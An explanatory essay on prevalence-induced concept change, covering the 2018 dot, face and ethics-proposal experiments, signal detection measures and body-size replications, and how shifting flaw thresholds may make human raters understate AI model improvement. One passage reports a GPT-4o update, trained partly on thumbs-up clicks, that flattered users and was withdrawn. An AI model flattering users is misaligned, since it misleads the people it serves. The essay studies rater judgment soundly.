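# Prevalence-Induced Concept Change and Shifting Flaw Thresholds in Human Raters

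## How a rater decides that something counts as a flaw

Prevalence-induced concept change is people's tendency to widen a category when its members become rarer among the items they see, and to narrow it when they become more common. Psychologists coined the term in 2018, after experiments in which people called more of the ambiguous dots blue once blue dots had become rare, and did much the same with threatening faces. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) describes the change at low prevalence as a broadening of the definition of a target. For people who judge the output of AI systems, the targets are usually flaws, and plain flaws have become rarer. If these raters widen their definition of "flawed" as the outputs improve, their verdicts will understate the improvement. AI companies use such verdicts to train and rank their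 models and to decide whether to release them.

Suppose a rater's instructions are to fail any answer that is wrong or misleading. A user asks a chatbot why June is warmer than December in Europe. The chatbot replies that Earth's axis tilts, so in June sunlight strikes the northern half of the planet more steeply and for more hours a day, "as that half leans in closer to the Sun". The explanation is correct, but the closing phrase is slightly misleading because a reader could think that distance causes the warmth (Earth is farthest from the Sun in early July). The rater passes this answer in March, then fails the same answer in September. Nobody can show that either verdict was a mistake, because the instructions don't define how misleading an answer must be to fail.

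We can place every answer on a severity scale from 0 (nothing to object to) to 10 (dangerously wrong). A clumsy sentence might score 1, the June answer's "leans in closer" 4, and the claim that summer comes because Earth is nearest the Sun 9. The flaw threshold is the severity at which a rater starts to call something a flaw. The June answer passes with a threshold of 5 and fails with a threshold of 3. A lower flaw threshold is therefore a stricter standard, which can be confusing because people usually call making a standard stricter "raising the bar."

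The June answer is close enough to the threshold that the same rater may judge it either way on different days, so one reversed verdict is weak evidence that the threshold has moved. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were, then rated the same pairs again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. They repeated their exact overall rating in 16 of 24 cases. The average change was only a third of a point on a five-point scale, but that is enough to turn a pass into a fail when an item is near the threshold. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews evidence that graders are inconsistent when they mark the same work twice, and that differences in examiners' strictness alone changed about one in twenty-five pass-or-fail results in a British clinical examination for doctors.

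### The response curve

To distinguish a shift in a rater's threshold from ordinary inconsistency, a researcher needs many verdicts on items of many severities. Plotting the percentage of "flawed" verdicts at each severity gives the response curve, which is usually S-shaped, rising from near zero for trivial blemishes to near 100% for gross errors. The threshold is the severity at which the curve crosses 50%. The steeper the rise, the more reliably the rater separates items just below the threshold from items just above it.

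A stricter rater has the same curve shifted to the left. Suppose, for illustration, that the curve is logistic (S-shaped) and its midpoint moves from severity 5 to severity 3. At severity 9, the share of answers flagged barely changes, from 98% to over 99%. At severity 1, it rises from 2% to 12%, and at severity 4, where the June answer sits, it rises from 27% to 73%. A change of standard therefore shows up mostly in borderline items, and could go almost entirely undetected in a test set containing only glaring errors and spotless answers.

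A drop in the number of bad answers does not by itself move this curve. If half of the severe errors are removed from the rater's queue, the rater will flag fewer answers overall but should be just as likely as before to flag an answer of severity 4. If that likelihood changes along with the mix of items, the rater's judgment has changed. Laboratory studies of concept change therefore plot curves rather than only counting verdicts.

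The horizontal axis is easy to construct in the laboratory. Lyu and colleagues used 100 shades running from purple to blue and asked people whether each dot was blue, so a leftward shift meant that people called more of the purplish shades blue. Misleading phrases have no ready-made scale, so somebody has to order the answers by severity first, and that person has a threshold too. If ten raters each have a steep curve but different thresholds, averaging their curves produces a shallower one, and a reader could mistake disagreement about standards for an inability to tell good answers from bad. Lyu and colleagues noticed this flattening among people who were free to define "blue" for themselves.

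### Hits, false alarms and the need for a right answer

Signal detection theory offers a second set of tools, for tasks in which each item truly is or is not what the rater is looking for. Flagging a real flaw is a hit, failing to flag one is a miss, and flagging a sound answer is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of real flaws that the rater flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers that the rater flags.

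The theory assumes that every item produces some inner strength of evidence, here an impression of wrongness, and that the rater says "flawed" when the impression exceeds a cut-off. Real flaws produce stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the neutral point midway between them. With z for the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

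d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A rater with a negative c is inclined to say "flawed", and one with a positive c is inclined to let things pass. These formulas assume that both groups follow normal curves with equal spread. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) works through a case with a hit rate of 93.3% and a false-alarm rate of 30.9%, which gives a d′ of 2 and a c of −0.5. Raising the cut-off by one standard deviation lowers the hit rate to 69.1% and the false-alarm rate to 6.7%. The observer now says yes less often, so c rises to +0.5, but still tells the two groups apart equally well, with a d′ of 2.

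The distinction between sensitivity and criterion matters in practice. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that radiologists in the 1940s were disturbed to find that they classified the same X-ray differently, partly because they used different criteria. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items later in a shift, usually because their criterion moves, and remedies for failing eyesight or attention would not help with that. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), the training session showed analysts 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, so they might have just learned to answer "AI" more often. However, their sensitivity rose by 0.36, meaning they got better at telling the two kinds of image apart, while the small shift in their criterion was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

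*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models decide to act, connects the two accounts by matching the slope of a response curve to d′ and its crossing point to c. But calculating d′ and c still requires knowing the right answers, while plotting the curve does not. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of a memory test that shows people only faces they have seen before. A person who says "yes" to all 25 may have a superb memory, or no memory and a habit of saying yes. Telling these apart requires including faces known to be new. In the analysts' test, the right answers were known because each picture came from either a camera or a generator.

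No independent fact settles whether "leans in closer" is a flaw. If a rater flags it, whether that counts as a hit or a false alarm depends on where someone else has drawn the line. Lyu and colleagues had to draw a line even for coloured dots. They cut their colour range in half, counted "blue" responses on the purple side as false alarms, and called the division arbitrary. Their d′ and c are still useful for comparing conditions as long as the line stays fixed, but they cannot show that the line is in the right place.

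### When the complaint rate stays flat

The following numbers are invented. A rater reads 1,000 chatbot answers in March and another 1,000 in September, after the developer has improved the model. The table sorts the answers by their worst fault.

| Worst fault in the answer | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 650 |
| Clumsy wording | 180 | 150 |
| Misleading phrase | 120 | 100 |
| Wrong detail | 120 | 60 |
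| Wrong conclusion | 80 | 40 |

In this example, a real flaw is a factual error, either in a detail or in the conclusion. Between March and September, the number of answers with real flaws halves, from 200 to 100 out of 1,000. In March the rater flags only factual errors and reports a flaw rate of 20%. By September the rater's threshold has dropped, so they also flag 100 answers with misleading phrases and report 20% again. With the March threshold, the September rate would have been 10%.

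Under the factual-error rule, the rater went from no false alarms in March to 100 among 900 sound answers in September. An editor who thinks misleading phrases were always flaws would instead conclude that the rater missed 120 flaws in March and none in September, and that the new standard is correct. On either reading, the model improved and the reported rate did not show it.

A manager who sees only the two 20% figures cannot tell why they match. The model may not have improved. It may have improved while the rater's threshold became stricter. The rater may instead have kept the same threshold but read more closely, noticing faults missed in March. Or users may have started asking harder questions, on which even a better model makes mistakes. More than one of these explanations may apply.

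Votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare the answers of two anonymous models, show this pattern. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that people rejected both answers as bad in 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, although the models had become far better in between. That rules out "no improvement" as an explanation and leaves the other three.

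Stricter thresholds and closer scrutiny are the hardest pair to separate. A September rater who fails the June answer may have noticed "leans in closer" in March and not minded it, or may not have noticed it until now. Either way the response curve moves left, and Chen and colleagues concede that they cannot tell the two apart from a vote alone. They use "pickier" for both. The difference matters for what to do next, because a rater who has started to notice real faults is doing the job better, while one who has started to mind trivial faults may not be.

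### Absolute and comparative verdicts

So far the rater has been giving absolute verdicts, such as "acceptable" or "bad", by judging one item against a standard held in mind. In a comparative verdict, the rater judges which of two items seen together is better. Chen and colleagues model this contrast in terms of quality, so here a higher threshold is stricter. In their model, a voter with threshold r sees two answers of perceived quality q₁ and q₂. The voter rejects both if the better one falls below r, and otherwise picks the better one. If the answers score 6.2 and 6.6, a voter with r = 6 picks the second answer, and a voter with r = 7 rejects both as bad. Both voters would pick the second if asked only which answer is better.

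Wixted likewise points out that people use no criterion in a forced-choice test, where they must pick one of two items, because they just take whichever item gives the stronger impression. An absolute verdict depends on a remembered standard, which memory of other items can shift. Range-frequency theory, for example, ties an item's rating to its place among the items seen. However, a comparison can't show whether the chosen item was any good, and closer reading can still affect the result because it may turn up a fault in only one of the two answers.

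AI developers use both absolute and comparative judgments. When they train a model on human feedback, they adjust it to produce more of the responses that people rate highly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to its GPT-4o model that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which are absolute judgments, as one of the training rewards. Before release, the company also looked at side-by-side preferences from a small group of users and had experienced staff try the model in what it calls "vibe checks". Some of those testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had reacted well, and within days it was withdrawing the update because the model flattered people. Public leaderboards rely mostly on comparison. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) ranks models by visitors' votes, and according to Constantin's *Arena,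 the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), every major AI lab uses it.

Raters now see few plain errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, which is all a rater normally sees, so a rater who read a hundred of these answers from one of those models would find two to four that were plainly wrong. Such errors are probably even rarer on easy questions in general, because the exam was built from questions that at least one recent model had already got wrong. They have not gone away, since the same five models averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

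## The 2018 experiments with dots, faces and research proposals

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, June 2018) named the phenomenon and reported seven studies of it, with 342 Harvard students in all. In *Your brain is always looking for problems, according to new research*, Levari (2018) gives the example of a neighbourhood-watch volunteer who starts out reporting burglaries and assaults. When those crimes become rare, the volunteer could relax, but Levari's group suspected that many volunteers would instead start calling the police about jaywalkers and people loitering at night. To test this, the group had students judge a long series of items, made the category they were looking for rarer partway through, and checked whether students now judged the same kinds of item differently.

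### A thousand dots

Study 1 had 21 student participants, after the experimenters excluded one who had a minor medical problem during the session. A coloured dot appeared on a screen for half a second, a question mark replaced it, and the student pressed a key marked "blue" or "not blue". Each student did this 1,000 times and could take a break every 50 dots. The dots came in 100 shades, from very purple to very blue. The experimenters split this range in half and drew each dot at random from the purple half or the blue half. Prevalence here means the chance that a dot came from the blue half.

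That chance stayed at 50% for a randomly chosen half of the students, the stable group. For the other half, the decreasing group, it was 50% for the first 200 dots, then 40%, 28% and 16% for 50 dots each, and 6% for the last 650. Both groups heard beforehand that some blocks might contain many blue dots and others only a few. Nobody told the students whether their answers were right, and Lyu and colleagues later found this lack of feedback to be decisive.

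Levari and colleagues then plotted two response curves for each group, one for the first 200 dots and one for the last 200. In the stable group the two curves nearly coincide. In the decreasing group the later curve lies to the left of the earlier one in the middle of the range. Students still called the most purple dots "not blue" and the bluest dots "blue", but they called more of the in-between shades blue than at the start. Fatigue, boredom and practice can't explain this shift, because the stable group also judged a thousand dots and didn't show it.

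The later curve is much better measured on its purple side, because at 6% prevalence a student's last 200 dots include about 12 from the blue half and 188 from the purple half. This happens to suit the experiment, since the claim is about purplish dots that people start to call blue.

The article shows the shift in graphs but gives no percentages for single shades. Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020), including Levari, repeated the task and reported such percentages in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*. Of the young adults in their decreasing group, 19% classified a dot a third of the way along the scale as blue in the first 200 trials, and 73% did in the last 200.

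### What the three-way interaction tests

Two curves can look different by chance, so the group also fitted a statistical model to every single verdict. It predicts the log-odds of a "blue" answer, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p) when p is the probability of that answer. The predictors are the dot's colour x, the trial number t and the student's group g (say, 0 for stable and 1 for decreasing):

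log-odds of "blue" = b₀ + b₁x + b₂t + b₃g + b₄xt + b₅xg + b₆tg + b₇xtg

The model also includes a separate starting threshold and rate of drift for each student. Clearer Thinking, which reran a later experiment of this kind in 2024, describes the same type of model in full.

Bluer dots get more "blue" answers, and b₁ measures how strongly the answers depend on colour. b₄ measures how that dependence changes over the session. The last coefficient, b₇, is the three-way interaction, which measures whether the change differs between the two groups. In Study 1 it was 12.50, with a 95% interval from 8.85 to 16.09. The interval is far from zero, which means that the change in the students' use of colour over the session depended on whether blue dots had become rare.

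The three-way interaction, b₇, picks up changes in the log-odds that are larger at some colours than at others, as when the log-odds stay put at the purple end and climb more and more steeply towards the blue end. Such a change pulls the 50% point to the left, other things being equal, but how far also depends on the other coefficients, so b₇ doesn't measure the distance the threshold moved. The threshold can even move when b₇ is zero. For the invented rater whose threshold fell from severity 5 to severity 3 while the curve kept its steepness, the log-odds of "flawed" rise by 2 at every severity. If we compared this rater with a steady colleague, the whole shift would go into b₆, and b₇ would be zero. Devine and colleagues call it "difficult and uninformative" to interpret the coefficient as an effect size.

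The plotted curves are needed to see what changed, because the coefficient shows only that something did. The conclusion doesn't depend heavily on this one model, because Levari and colleagues got the same basic pattern from a Bayesian version of it and from an ordinary analysis of variance on grouped responses. They also analysed no data until they had finished recruiting, so they couldn't have stopped when the results happened to look good.

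### Forewarning, sudden change and rising prevalence

In Study 2, with 39 students, the experimenters explicitly told the decreasing group that blue dots would become less common and the stable group that their number would stay the same. The decreasing group still began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

People who say that warnings don't help usually mean this "forewarning", which told students about the dots but not about people's tendency to call purple dots blue when blue ones become rare. Neuroscience News' *The Problem with Solving Problems*, a text from Harvard, describes participants as warned to look out for the phenomenon, which goes further than the experiment did. In it, Daniel Gilbert, the senior psychologist on the project, concludes that being aware of the problem isn't enough to prevent it. That may well be true, but Study 2 tested awareness of falling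 prevalence. The equivalent for someone who rates chatbot answers would be hearing that the new model makes fewer mistakes than the old one. A rater who had read about concept change would also know about the effect itself, and none of the seven studies included such a person.

Study 4 tested whether prevalence has to decline gradually to produce the effect, since a sudden drop might alert people to the change and help them adjust. Among 37 students, some saw prevalence fall in steps as before, while others saw it go from 50% to 6% between one dot and the next. Both groups differed from the stable group, by 15.92 and 15.26 on the three-way interaction, and the difference between them was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The interval for that difference runs from about −4 to 5, so a moderate advantage for either schedule remains possible, but sudden change clearly doesn't protect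 people from the effect. This matters for AI because the mix of outputs can change overnight when a developer replaces one model with another.

Study 5 reversed the schedule with 22 students. Blue dots made up 6% of the first 200 and rose to 50% by dot 351. The curve now moved to the right, and students no longer used "blue" for in-between shades that they had called blue earlier. This result helps rule out the idea that long sessions make people press "blue" more. It also means that the effect can favour a bad system, because raters who move from a good model to a worse one may become more forgiving as flaws become more common.

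### What instruction and payment did

Study 3 tested whether telling raters to be consistent would fix the problem. It divided 91 students into four groups, and each student judged 800 dots. Two groups repeated the stable and decreasing conditions of Study 1. A third group saw the same decrease but was told to do their best to judge a dot the same way if it appeared again. The fourth group received this instruction and the offer of a $10 bonus for each of the five most consistent participants.

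The table lists the three-way interactions from all the dot studies, each measured against the stable group in the same study. Positive numbers indicate that the concept of "blue" widened, and negative numbers indicate that it narrowed.

| Study | Group compared with the stable group | Three-way interaction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decreasing | 12.50 | 8.85 to 16.09 |
| 2 | Decreasing, told in advance | 21.74 | 17.83 to 25.77 |
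| 3 | Decreasing | 21.98 | 18.44 to 25.49 |
| 3 | Decreasing, with instruction | 27.84 | 23.72 to 31.88 |
| 3 | Decreasing, with instruction and payment | 15.34 | 12.13 to 18.38 |
| 4 | Decreasing gradually | 15.92 | 11.63 to 20.36 |
| 4 | Decreasing abruptly | 15.26 | 11.04 to 19.45 |
| 5 | Increasing | −8.13 | −12.31 to −4.05 |

Levari and colleagues summarize Study 3 by saying, correctly, that the effect appeared in every condition, but its size varied. Compared with the group that received no instruction, the interaction was larger by 5.86 in the group that received only the instruction and smaller by 6.64 in the group that received the instruction plus payment. Since both of these groups received the instruction, the fair test of payment is to compare them, and they differ by 12.50. All three differences are statistically significant.

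The article doesn't explain why asking people to be consistent seemed to make them less so, and there may be nothing to explain. The plain decreasing group in Study 3 and the gradual group in Study 4 went through exactly the same procedure, yet their interactions, each measured against that study's own stable group, were 21.98 and 15.92, a difference of about 6. The apparent harm from the instruction is no bigger than that, and the net benefit of instruction and payment together is only slightly bigger. Comparisons within one randomised study deserve more trust than comparisons between studies, but a gap of 6 or 7 is too small to support a theory. The effect of adding payment to the instruction is about twice as large and therefore better supported.

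Levari takes the result as a sign that the behaviour isn't entirely under conscious control, since otherwise people would have stayed consistent to win the prize. Effort probably has some influence, though, because payment seems to have reduced the shift. The incentive was also small, $50 shared among five winners, and wanting to be consistent doesn't help much if you can't remember how you judged a particular shade 600 dots ago. A modest reward didn't remove the effect, but a larger one, or a colour chart to check against, might have reduced it further.

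### Faces

Colour might be a special case, because the visual system adapts to what it sees, so Study 6 tested judgments of threat instead. The experimenters took computer-generated faces that people in earlier research had rated as the most and least threatening, and morphed one into the other to make a sequence of 60 faces. Each of 48 students saw 800 faces for half a second each and pressed "threat" or "no threat". As in the earlier studies, the share of faces from the threatening half fell from 50% to 6% in the decreasing group.

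Students in that group became more likely to call a face a threat at the end than at the start, while those in the stable group did not. The three-way interaction was 4.84, with an interval from 3.12 to 6.53. The threat and blueness scales aren't comparable, so although this estimate is a quarter of the one for blueness, it doesn't show that the concept of threat is a quarter as elastic.

### Research proposals

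Study 7 most resembles the work of rating AI output, because the students had to read. They played members of an institutional review board, the committee that decides whether a study on human subjects may go ahead. Levari writes that the research group expected moral judgments to be steadier than judgments of colour or threat, since if violence is wrong today it should be wrong tomorrow, however much of it you see.

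The experimenters first had to build a scale for the proposals' ethics, which can't be read off screen settings as a dot's colour can. They wrote 381 short proposals, averaging about 25 words, and recruited 361 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person earned $1 for reading 76 proposals and rating, from 1 ("definitely not") to 7 ("definitely"), whether researchers should be allowed to run the experiment. A proposal's average rating became its "objective ethicality". Levari and colleagues admit that the ratings are subjective and say they use "objective" only for consistency with the other studies.

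Proposals with an average above 6 counted as ethical, those above 4 and up to 6 as ambiguous, and the rest as unethical. One ethical proposal would ask people to list cities they wanted to visit, and an unethical one would have them lick frozen human faeces. In an ambiguous one, participants would receive a plant and be told that "it is a natural remedy for itching. In reality, it will cause itching", and the researchers would record their reaction.

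Within each category, the experimenters kept the proposals on which raters agreed most closely, which left 113 ethical, 80 ambiguous and 80 unethical. The ambiguous proposals were therefore ones that most raters placed somewhere in the middle. The selection tended to exclude proposals that half the raters thought fine and the other half thought outrageous, but real disputes about AI answers often look more like that.

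If people judge each item against the others they have seen, then so did the raters who made the scale. The experimenters had provisionally classed 17 of the 61 proposals in each rater's main set as unethical. The averages reflect how bad each proposal looked among the others, and a different mix might have produced different averages. This doesn't invalidate the experiment, because the same scale applied to both groups and to the start and end of the session, but the "objective" scale can't be assumed to be independent of context.

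In Study 7, 84 students each judged 240 proposals by pressing "approve" or "reject", with no time limit. In the stable group, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. In the decreasing group, the share was 33.3% for the first 96 proposals, fell in steps to 25%, 16.6% and 8.3%, and stayed at about 4% for the last 72. The analysis this time compared the first 48 proposals with the last 48, which in the decreasing group included about two unethical ones.

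Students in the decreasing group rejected more of the ambiguous proposals by the end than at the start, while those in the stable group rejected about as many. The interaction was 5.10, with an interval from 3.09 to 7.10. The effect seems to be weaker than with dots. Devine and colleagues note that the ethics task produced the smallest effects in the 2018 data. When they reran it, young adults' rejections of one middling proposal rose from 33% to 50%, a much smaller increase than for the purplish dot.

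### Contradiction without a mistake

Levari and colleagues say they can't calculate d′ and c because no answer to their questions is objectively correct. They divided the colours into a blue half and a purple half only to control how often each appeared. Lyu and colleagues later used such a division to mark answers right or wrong.

Suppose a student presses "not blue" at dot 150 for a shade just on the purple side of the middle, then presses "blue" for the identical shade at dot 900. Under any fixed definition of blue, one of those answers is wrong. It's the second if blue begins at the halfway point, and the first if blue begins a few shades closer to purple. Nothing in the experiment favours either definition, so we can tell that the student was inconsistent but not which answer was the mistake. A supervisor who checked either answer on its own would find nothing to correct, and the same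 goes for a supervisor who spot-checks verdicts on chatbot answers.

Students in the stable group must also have reversed their judgements occasionally, but their reversals roughly cancelled out, while the decreasing group's reversals were more often towards "blue".

The evidence of inconsistency is less direct for the proposals. The counts are consistent with no student reading the same proposal twice, since the decreasing schedule calls for about 47 unethical proposals, and the remaining 193 equal the 113 ethical and 80 ambiguous ones combined. If so, no student approved the itching plant early on and rejected it later. Instead, students later rejected proposals that the online raters had scored about the same as ones the students had approved earlier. Anyone who thinks the later proposals really were worse has to dispute the raters' averages, which is hard to argue because the stable group's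 judgments stayed steady.

### Ripe fruit and felonies

Levari and colleagues say that whether these shifts are a failure depends on the concept. When yellow bananas run out, a shopper should start counting speckled ones as ripe, because it is sensible to judge ripeness by what else is for sale. But what counts as a felony, a field goal or a tumour should not depend on how many there have been lately. For example, a police officer who sees fewer assaults should not start treating jaywalking as assault.

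In Neuroscience News, Gilbert gives the example of an emergency-room doctor. A patient with a broken arm has to wait on a night with many gunshot wounds, but on a quiet Sunday the doctor should see the same patient at once, and it would be silly to insist on the old definition of "needing immediate attention". A radiologist, by contrast, has to be able to notice that the tumours are gone.

Whether the threshold for "flawed" should shift depends on what the verdict is for. An editor who can fix ten answers a day should fix the ten worst, even as the answers improve and the worst become milder. But someone who reports the share of flawed answers each quarter needs the word to mean the same thing each time. These needs conflict when a company uses one set of verdicts for both purposes.

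The 2018 paper says that concept change occurred in its studies "when it should not have". That judgment is easiest to defend for Study 3, where two of the groups had been asked to keep their answers constant. In the other dot studies, nobody told the students that "blue" had to mean the same thing throughout, so a student who took it to mean "bluish, compared with the rest" broke no rule. The review board is a better example of a standard that should stay constant, since whether an experiment is acceptable shouldn't depend on the other proposals.

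Levari recommends defining categories as clearly as possible when consistency matters, and perhaps writing down at the outset what belongs in them. This is sensible advice, but none of the seven studies tested it. Gilbert said at the time that no one knew what would prevent the effect.

### How far the results reach

All the participants were Harvard students, mostly around 20 years old, and each took part in a single session. The studies show that a standard can shift within one sitting, but not whether the shift lasts overnight or continues over the months a professional rater might spend on successive versions of a model. Age may also matter, since Devine and colleagues found a smaller shift in people over 60.

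Speed is another difference. Devine and colleagues estimate that about 0.85 seconds passed between dots and about 5 seconds between proposals. Checking a chatbot's answer can take minutes, which gives the memory of earlier items time to fade and the rater time to look at the guidelines.

Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe the original task as a forced choice between two categories, with items that vary along a single continuous dimension. Both features probably make a moving threshold easier to see. Students who were unsure about a dot had no "can't tell" key and had to answer yes or no. The dots differed only in how blue they were, whereas AI answers can differ in accuracy, politeness and how current they are. The research proposals also varied in many ways, from deception to disgust, but the analysis placed them all on a single scale.

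The category the students were judging made up a third or a half of what they saw at first, then fell to 4% or 6%. For raters of the best current models, flaws may be near the bottom of that range from the start, and the experiments didn't test what happens when something already rare becomes rarer.

The article's best-known suggestion is that people overlook progress because their concepts grow as problems shrink. But a person can call more purple dots blue and still know that there are fewer blue dots than before. The experimenters state that they report every measure they took, and they list no question about whether the students thought blue dots, threats or unethical proposals had become less common. In Study 2, the decreasing group was told in advance that blue dots would become less common.

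## Body size and mental illness: looking for the effect elsewhere

If people widen a category whenever its members become rare, the effect should also appear well outside the 2018 studies of dots, faces and research proposals. Devine, Germain and colleagues (2022) looked for it in *Changes in the Prevalence of Thin Bodies Bias Young Women's Judgments*. They suspected that media full of thin women make ordinary women look overweight by comparison, even if no one says that thin is good.

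The 419 participants were women aged 18 to 28, who took part online. Each saw 800 computer-generated images of women's bodies, one at a time for half a second each, and pressed a key to judge each body "overweight" or "not overweight". The images came from a set of 60 that ranged from emaciated to extremely obese. For 206 of the women, half the images came from the thin end of the range throughout. For the other 213, the proportion of thin bodies was 50% for the first 200 images, then rose in steps to 94% and stayed there from image 351 onwards. Heavier bodies therefore fell from 50% to 6% of the images these women saw, much as blue dots had in the original experiments.

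The women's idea of "overweight" widened (three-way interaction = 3.85, standard error = 0.38). The paper's example is a body with a body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of 23.35, well inside the normal range of 18.5 to 24.9. Women who saw thin bodies more and more often judged this body overweight 11% of the time in the first 200 images and 25% of the time in the last 200. In the stable group, the rate went from 8% to 9%.

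Before and after the task, each woman also picked the image most like her own body and said whether it was overweight. Contrary to Devine and colleagues' prediction, women who saw more thin bodies did not become more likely to call themselves overweight. The image they picked was, if anything, slightly thinner than before. An exploratory analysis found that the women whose judgements of other bodies shifted most towards "overweight" were also more likely to shift their judgement of their own body that way. The evidence for this is weak (p = 0.025), and Devine and colleagues ask for a replication before anyone relies on it.

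### The Clearer Thinking replication

Clearer Thinking runs a project that replicates studies from randomly selected recent papers in prestigious psychology journals. In 2024 it reran the main part of the body-size experiment with 201 women. The interaction was 0.53 (95% interval −0.38 to 1.43), which is in the predicted direction but statistically indistinguishable from zero. FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists this replication as "failed" in its atlas of replications.

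Clearer Thinking itself doesn't count the result as strong evidence against the effect, because of how the experiment sorted its images. The boundary was the modelling software's default body, which had a BMI of 19.79. The 30 thinner bodies formed the thin group and the 30 heavier ones formed the "overweight" group, whose thinnest body had a BMI of 21.55. Women in the original study judged that body not overweight 96% of the time. The bodies they disagreed about had BMIs from about 23 to 32, and all of these were in the "overweight" group, which the experimenters were making rare.

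In the last 200 images, a woman in the group with rising thinness saw only about 12 "overweight" bodies, drawn from a set of 30, so she had about a one in three chance of seeing the body with a BMI of 23.35 at all. Across all 213 women, that body appeared 80 times in 42,600 showings. The 25% that the paper describes as a quarter of participants is therefore 20 out of 80 judgments, and sampling error alone could move it by nine or ten percentage points either way.

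The replication's sample size was wrong for the same reason. Devine and colleagues had calculated from a simulation that 140 women would give them an 89% chance of detecting the effect. The simulation assumed that the bodies nearest the default would be the hardest to classify and would shift most. Devine told Clearer Thinking by email that the data had shown otherwise. The error did not affect the original study because its questions about women's own bodies required about 400 participants anyway. Clearer Thinking dropped those questions, relied on the simulation and chose a sample of 200.

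Low power can't be the whole explanation, though. An underpowered study should produce an interval wide enough to include the original estimate, and this interval stops below it, at 1.43. Taken at face value, the two coefficients contradict each other, but both come from a model that assumes all women respond equally steeply to body size, which probably makes the intervals too narrow. Clearer Thinking also found that noise in the data for the rarely shown heavy bodies was distorting the fitted curves.

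The raw verdicts agree much better than the coefficients do. The table gives the percentage of "overweight" verdicts on the five borderline bodies in the last 200 images.

| BMI | Original, thin bodies rising | Original, stable | Replication, thin bodies rising | Replication, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.35 | 25% | 10% | 16% | 11% |
| 25.37 | 28% | 22% | 34% | 25% |
| 27.37 | 44% | 35% | 43% | 36% |
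| 29.57 | 54% | 52% | 69% | 53% |
| 31.84 | 61% | 57% | 60% | 59% |

The group with rising thinness gave more "overweight" judgments in all ten comparisons, and the gap averages between 7 and 8 points in both studies. This evidence is suggestive at best, because each replication figure for that group rests on 35 to 51 showings and the table does not adjust for any difference between the groups at the start. Still, the replication is better described as inconclusive than as failed. The replication also leaves the original finding less secure than a coefficient ten times its standard error would suggest.

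### Why borderline items have to keep appearing

Clearer Thinking proposes raising the boundary to a BMI of 31.84, so that the borderline bodies fall into the category that becomes more common, and creating more images in that range. The dot experiments already had this advantage because most of the disputed shades were on the purple side. The body-size study collected most of its data on bodies that were unlikely to show an effect. In the group that saw thin bodies become more common, each of the four bodies just below the boundary came up about 1,300 times in total over the last 200 images, but women called them overweight only 3% or 4% of the time.

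The same thing can happen to anyone who monitors people rating AI output, because a better model may produce fewer borderline answers as well as fewer bad ones. When the invented rater's threshold drops, the chance of flagging an answer of severity 4 rises from 27% to 73%. That change would be obvious with 100 such answers in the queue. With only five, a rater whose threshold had not moved would still flag three or more about one time in eight, and one whose threshold had dropped would flag two or fewer just as often, so a supervisor could easily conclude that nothing had changed.

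When borderline answers are too rare for anyone to measure a shift in a rater's threshold, the shift also does little harm at first, because it affects few answers. It would start to matter if the rater moved on to harder questions, where borderline answers are common again.

### Male bodies

The effect also seems to depend on the category people are judging. In *Changes in the Prevalence of Muscular, but Not Thin, Bodies* (2024), Devine, Germain and colleagues tested 164 young men on images of male bodies. When muscular bodies became more common, the men increasingly judged average bodies to be non-muscular. No such shift appeared when they judged whether bodies were overweight.

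One explanation is that people come to the laboratory with learned expectations, some firmer than others. In *Misalignment between perceptual boundaries and weight categories reflects a new normal* (2021), people classified 120 body images by weight. They consistently judged overweight men and underweight women to be normal weight, so they evidently used different boundaries for the two sexes. If men have a broad and settled idea of a normal-weight man, a few hundred pictures may not be enough to change it.

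This can't be the full story, because young women have also spent their lives looking at women, and their judgments did seem to shift. Norms for male bodies can shift too. In *Visual body size norms and the under-detection of overweight and obesity* (2017), people who had just seen photographs of men with obesity chose a larger male body as average, and set a higher upper limit for "normal", than people who had seen men of normal weight. Another possibility is that the men rarely saw the bodies they would have found hard to classify, as happened in the women's study. Finding an effect for one category but not another also doesn't establish that the two differ, because that requires comparing them directly.

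Devine and colleagues also fitted a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up until it reaches a limit. Based on the model, they attributed the shift for muscularity to less cautious responding, meaning that the men settled for less evidence before they pressed a key. The result may therefore not extend to people who have ten minutes to read an answer. If the contrast between the two categories is real, a rater may also have more than one threshold. The same person might hold steady on factual errors while becoming stricter about tone.

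### Repeating the original tasks

The research-proposal task has few replications. In a 2020 study, Devine and colleagues reran it with 60 younger adults and 60 adults over 60. The younger adults showed the effect, with an interaction of 1.19 and a standard error of 0.22. For the older adults, the estimate was 0.21 and not significant. The study replicated the effect in young adults, but it was not independent, since Levari was a coauthor.

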